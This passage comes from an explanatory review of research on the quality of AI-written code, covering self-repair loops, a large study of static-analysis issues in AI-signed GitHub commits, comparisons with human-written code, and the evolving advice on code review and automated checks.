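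The loop roughly halved the number of issues compared with best-of-four, but the judge preferred the best-of-four programs. The other three models in the main experiment showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, which might have biased its scores, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also preferred best-of-four for three of the four models. Human raters saw no clear difference. The loop did better for one model and worse for another on a measure of how hard the code is to follow. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the loop, which often stopped early and so used fewer calls.

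On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the loop solved 90% of tasks with Opus and best-of-four solved 98%. But HumanEval+ is old and probably contaminated, and Kadam did not find that the loop did worse than best-of-four on the new contest problems.

Asking for maintainable code at the start did not help either. With a single call, this instruction increased the number of issues per thousand lines on all four models. If ChatGPT behaved like these newer models, the instruction would not have reduced the warnings in the 2024 study.

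### Why the results are compatible

These studies mostly tested different things. Arimbur's main experiment and that of Blyth and colleagues compare a repaired program with the model's first attempt, while Olausson and colleagues and Kadam compare it with the best of several attempts. A repair can easily improve on the first attempt and still be worse than the best of several. The feedback also differed. Kadam's loop gave the model linter warnings and used tests only to accept or reject the result, so it provides little evidence about repairs based on failed tests, where Arimbur found gains.

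In a user study that Kadam reviewed, people rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied a static analysis tool. The 2024 study's fix rate of over 60% for Python maintainability issues is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could follow a linter's instructions, but much weaker evidence that it made the code easier to maintain.

For weaker models, Arimbur suggests repairing the program when the error message identifies the cause and starting again when it shows only a wrong answer. The 2024 results for wrong outputs partly support this, since ChatGPT did better on them when it received no details and was freer to write something new.

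## AI-written code in real projects and the authors' advice on review

The 2024 study used short exercises that nobody has to maintain. Three of its researchers, Yue Liu, Ratnadira Widyasari and David Lo, later joined three others to study AI-written code in working software. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), they examined 302,579 AI-written changes to 6,299 public projects on GitHub. They found that 9.1% of the changes introduced at least one issue that static analysis could detect, and that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in the code when they last checked. The "debt" is technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that save time now but require maintenance work later. The group posted the paper in March 2026 and changed some of its figures in later versions, the latest from October.

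### How they traced the issues

Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, which stores the altered lines, the author's name and a short message. Some AI assistants sign their commits, either as the author or in a line that begins "Co-authored-by". Liu and colleagues collected commits with these signatures from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They kept only commits that changed working code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and only assistants with more than 10,000 commits. That left Claude (138,249 commits), GitHub Copilot (about 118,000), Cursor, Devin and Gemini.

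They then took three steps for each commit:

1. They ran static analysis on the code as it stood before and after the commit.
2. They counted an issue as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed.
3. They looked for the same issue in the latest version of the project. Line numbers shift as a file changes, so they matched issues by the rule, the message and the surrounding code.

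This avoids blaming an assistant for faults that were already there. Two of the authors also checked the signatures on 100 commits by hand and confirmed 99. The other commit came from a project that was no longer online.

### What they found

| Type of issue | New issues | Share of all | Commits affected | Issues per affected commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 16.8 |
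| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 17.5 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 4.4 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 17.5 |

The most common code smell was a handler that catches every kind of error, which can hide real failures. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that loads a file and, if anything goes wrong, continues without reporting the error.

The share of commits with a new issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. (Weighted by the number of commits, the five published rates average 9.9%, which does not quite match the 9.1% figure.) Claude added the most issues per commit, at 1.95, and Devin the fewest, at 0.89. The authors warn that people may use the assistants for different kinds of work, so these figures are not a ranking of quality.

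About 91% of commits had no issues, while the rest averaged 17.5 each. If the issues had been spread at random, about 80% of commits would have had at least one. Size probably explains some of this concentration, since larger commits have more room for faults. One mistake can also set off many warnings, because a linter may report every place where a program uses an undefined name. Undefined names made up 82% of the correctness issues, so the 28,931 issues may come from far fewer separate mistakes. The share of affected commits is therefore a better guide than the total to how often AI-written changes cause trouble. Most of the cleanup is also limited to a small number of commits, which a linter can identify automatically.

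AI commits also fixed problems in old code. They removed 439,817 code smells, more than they added, but the difference is under 2% and too small to mean much. They added more correctness issues than they removed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that smells follow simple patterns, whereas the other two kinds require understanding what the program does. That may be right, but they also cite research in which technical debt in human projects grew mainly when people added new code, so human commits might show the same imbalance.

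Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 remained in the latest version. The survival rate was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those over nine months old (22.8%). If the older and newer commits were otherwise alike, most of the issues that disappeared did so within weeks, and those that lasted longer tended to stay. An issue also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file, so its disappearance does not mean anyone noticed it.

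One serious and lasting fault was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin made a commit that, judging by its title, was meant to undo an accidental change to the program's caching. In one function, the commit passed on a setting with `cache=cache`, but the function had no variable called `cache`. Python does not check for this mistake in advance, so the fault stayed hidden until the line ran and crashed with a `NameError`. The maintainer removed the setting 42 days later. A linter reports such a mistake at once, and any test that ran the line would have failed.

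Developers sometimes removed trivial faults sooner than more serious ones. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, the maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. But the latest version of a search tool still contained a web request with no time limit, which Devin had added in December 2024. Such a request can leave a program waiting forever if the other server does not answer.

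### How reliable the counts are

Two authors checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged 85 to be real and the other 14 to be false alarms, a precision of 85.9%. They also report a recall of 100%, but their sample contained only issues that the tools had reported, so it could not reveal any that the tools had missed.

The survival rate is less certain than it looks. The authors' accuracy figures imply that their software marked 45 of the 99 sampled issues as still present, twice the share in the full data, so the sample was evidently not typical. The authors checked the sample by hand and found that six of those 45 issues were gone and that nine of the 54 marked as gone were still present. If the same proportions of issues marked present and issues marked gone are wrong in the full data, the true survival rate is about 33%. But if the software instead misses surviving issues, and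 marks resolved ones as present, as often as it did in the sample, the true rate is about 16%.

The study also covers only commits openly labelled as AI-generated. It misses code pasted in from a chatbot, which carries no such label, and a labelled commit may contain human edits.

For the same reason, Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones. They argue that any set of supposedly human commits would include some unlabelled AI code, which could bias the results. This is a fair reason, but without the comparison the study cannot show whether human programmers would have introduced fewer issues or fixed them sooner. They cite earlier work in which code smells persisted for a long time in human-written code.

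Comparing the 47% in the 2024 study with the 9.1% in 2026 also doesn't show whether the share of faulty AI code fell. The 47% is a share of complete programs, with every line checked by linters, while the 9.1% is a share of commits, which may change only a line or two of a large program. If ten commits build up a file and one of them adds an unused variable, only 10% of the commits have an issue, but the finished file has one too. The studies also covered different languages, linters and AI models. Programmers could correct an assistant's code before committing it, whereas the 2024 study checked exactly what ChatGPT wrote.

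### Comparisons with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the comparison with human-written code that Liu and colleagues avoided. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, they searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected 19,816 files. They matched these with 36,467 human-written files from the same projects, in the same languages and of similar size where possible. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, gave 12.81 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 11.58 per thousand lines of human code. The rates for errors were almost identical. AI code had slightly fewer critical security alerts but twice as many high-severity ones, the next level down (0.934 against 0.464 per thousand lines). Some of the "human" files may contain unlabelled AI code, which would make any real difference look smaller.

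Researchers at Google had much better records because the company they studied logs which characters come from an AI tool as the programmer writes. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, analysed 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026, looking more closely at those in C++. AI-generated C++ had 0.94 times the human rate of correctness and safety warnings and 1.08 times the rate of maintainability warnings. It did worse on efficiency, with 1.23 times as many warnings about wasted computing resources. These figures describe code that had already passed review, so the AI's first drafts may have been worse.

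Studies that follow code after it enters a project disagree more. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 projects for a year. Later commits changed or removed AI-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but they corrected AI-written lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. AI commits also introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity security findings per line as human commits.

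Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that 3.68% of AI agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests.

There is contrary evidence too. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of GitHub projects, found that programmers reverted (undid) Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. It also examined more than 60 million human bug fixes and found that the previous commit to the same file was made by an AI less often than chance would predict. However, that commit may not be the one that caused the bug.

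Some of this disagreement comes from researchers' methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of an analysis of how soon people change AI-written code. In 15 of 22 versions, people seemed to change Devin's code sooner than human code. After the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 of the 22 still showed this. They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, and the result for corrections depended on how they sorted commits into bug fixes and other changes. The higher rate of bug fixes is plausible but not firmly established. The evidence for more high-severity security warnings is somewhat stronger, since Mao and colleagues and Xia and Miller found it with different tools and different ways of identifying AI code.

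None of the linter counts include faults that the tools cannot recognise. For example, no linter could have detected that ChatGPT's staircase program in the 2024 study gave the wrong answer. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers planted 31 defects in pull requests and ran nine free static analysis tools on them, which together found eight. The researchers used standard settings with no project-specific rules, so a team that configured its tools might do better, and planted defects may differ from natural ones.

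### How the advice developed

The 2024 study gave vague advice on using ChatGPT's code. Liu and colleagues wrote that developers and users "still need to take appropriate measures" to improve the code, which could mean anything from a quick read to a full audit.

In his own paper on the future of the field, *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering*, Lo (2023) argued that people can trust AI tools too little or too much. Programmers will not adopt a tool they distrust, but novices may expect flawless results. Language models make excessive trust more likely, because their output can look fluent and correct while containing subtle mistakes. Lo headed his proposals with Ronald Reagan's phrase "Trust but verify". To match people's trust to what a tool can do, he called for ways to detect false output, continual unbiased evaluation, and audits or accreditation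 of AI tools.

Lo expected the next generation of tools to be more capable but still to need "close supervision". Only later would they become "smart workmates" that could work responsibly with little oversight, and he gave no date for this. Programmers do not seem to have waited. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. (Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.)

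By 2026, the advice had become much more specific. In the 2026 repository study, Liu and colleagues tell programmers to:

- review AI-generated code carefully whichever assistant wrote it, since all five produced similar kinds of issues
- make tests, static analysis and security checks part of their normal work
- pay particular attention to correctness and security
- keep monitoring AI-written code after merging it, and set aside time to repair what has built up

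They also ask the makers of AI tools to label AI-written code clearly, so that reviewers can judge the risk.

### Whether the evidence supports more review

Both the 2024 study and the 2026 repository study found faults in AI-written code, but neither measured human review. These findings alone do not show that people should review the code more closely. That conclusion also needs evidence that programmers accept AI code too readily and that closer review would catch faults they now miss.

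Liu and colleagues rely on other people's research for the claim that programmers trust AI too much, and that research is less clear-cut than they suggest. They cite a study by Sabouri and colleagues as evidence of over-trust, but elsewhere in the paper they cite the same study for the finding that developers kept only 52% of an AI's suggestions after reviewing them. Developers who reject almost half of the suggestions are not accepting them blindly, although they may still keep the wrong ones.

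It is also unclear whether closer review would help. The authors say that many code smells are easy to overlook in review, so more review might not remove them. They did not separate reviewed commits from unreviewed ones, so the surviving issues could reflect too little review or ineffective review.

Xia and Miller provide more direct evidence. In projects where people merged more pull requests without review, AI-written code needed more maintenance relative to human code, about 6% more for each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. This supports the advice only weakly, because the result was barely statistically significant and the six project characteristics they examined explained, together, only 6% of the variation between projects. "Maintenance" also includes improvements, not just repairs, and teams that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

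At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review threads that the programmer had to resolve before submitting the code as human changes did. Programmers later reverted the AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human ones. Tran and colleagues conclude that reviewers and automated checks catch the fatal errors, which is reasonable, though they had no unreviewed changes for comparison. The AI-generated changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33, which would attract more comments even if the code were equally good. Liu and colleagues do not weigh the extra time that review can take. The AI-generated changes took 1.19 times as long to merge.

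The case for automated checks is stronger. Static analysis tools found every issue in the 2026 repository study, so programmers who ran the same tools before merging would have seen the same warnings, including the one in Firecrawl. The main drawback is false alarms, which Lo's 2023 paper gave as one reason many professionals avoid these tools. A team that sees hundreds of warnings about unused variables may stop reading them. One solution is to block a merge only for correctness and security warnings, which made up about 11% of the issues in the 2026 study. Human reviewers could then focus on what the tools cannot check, such as whether the program does what its users need.
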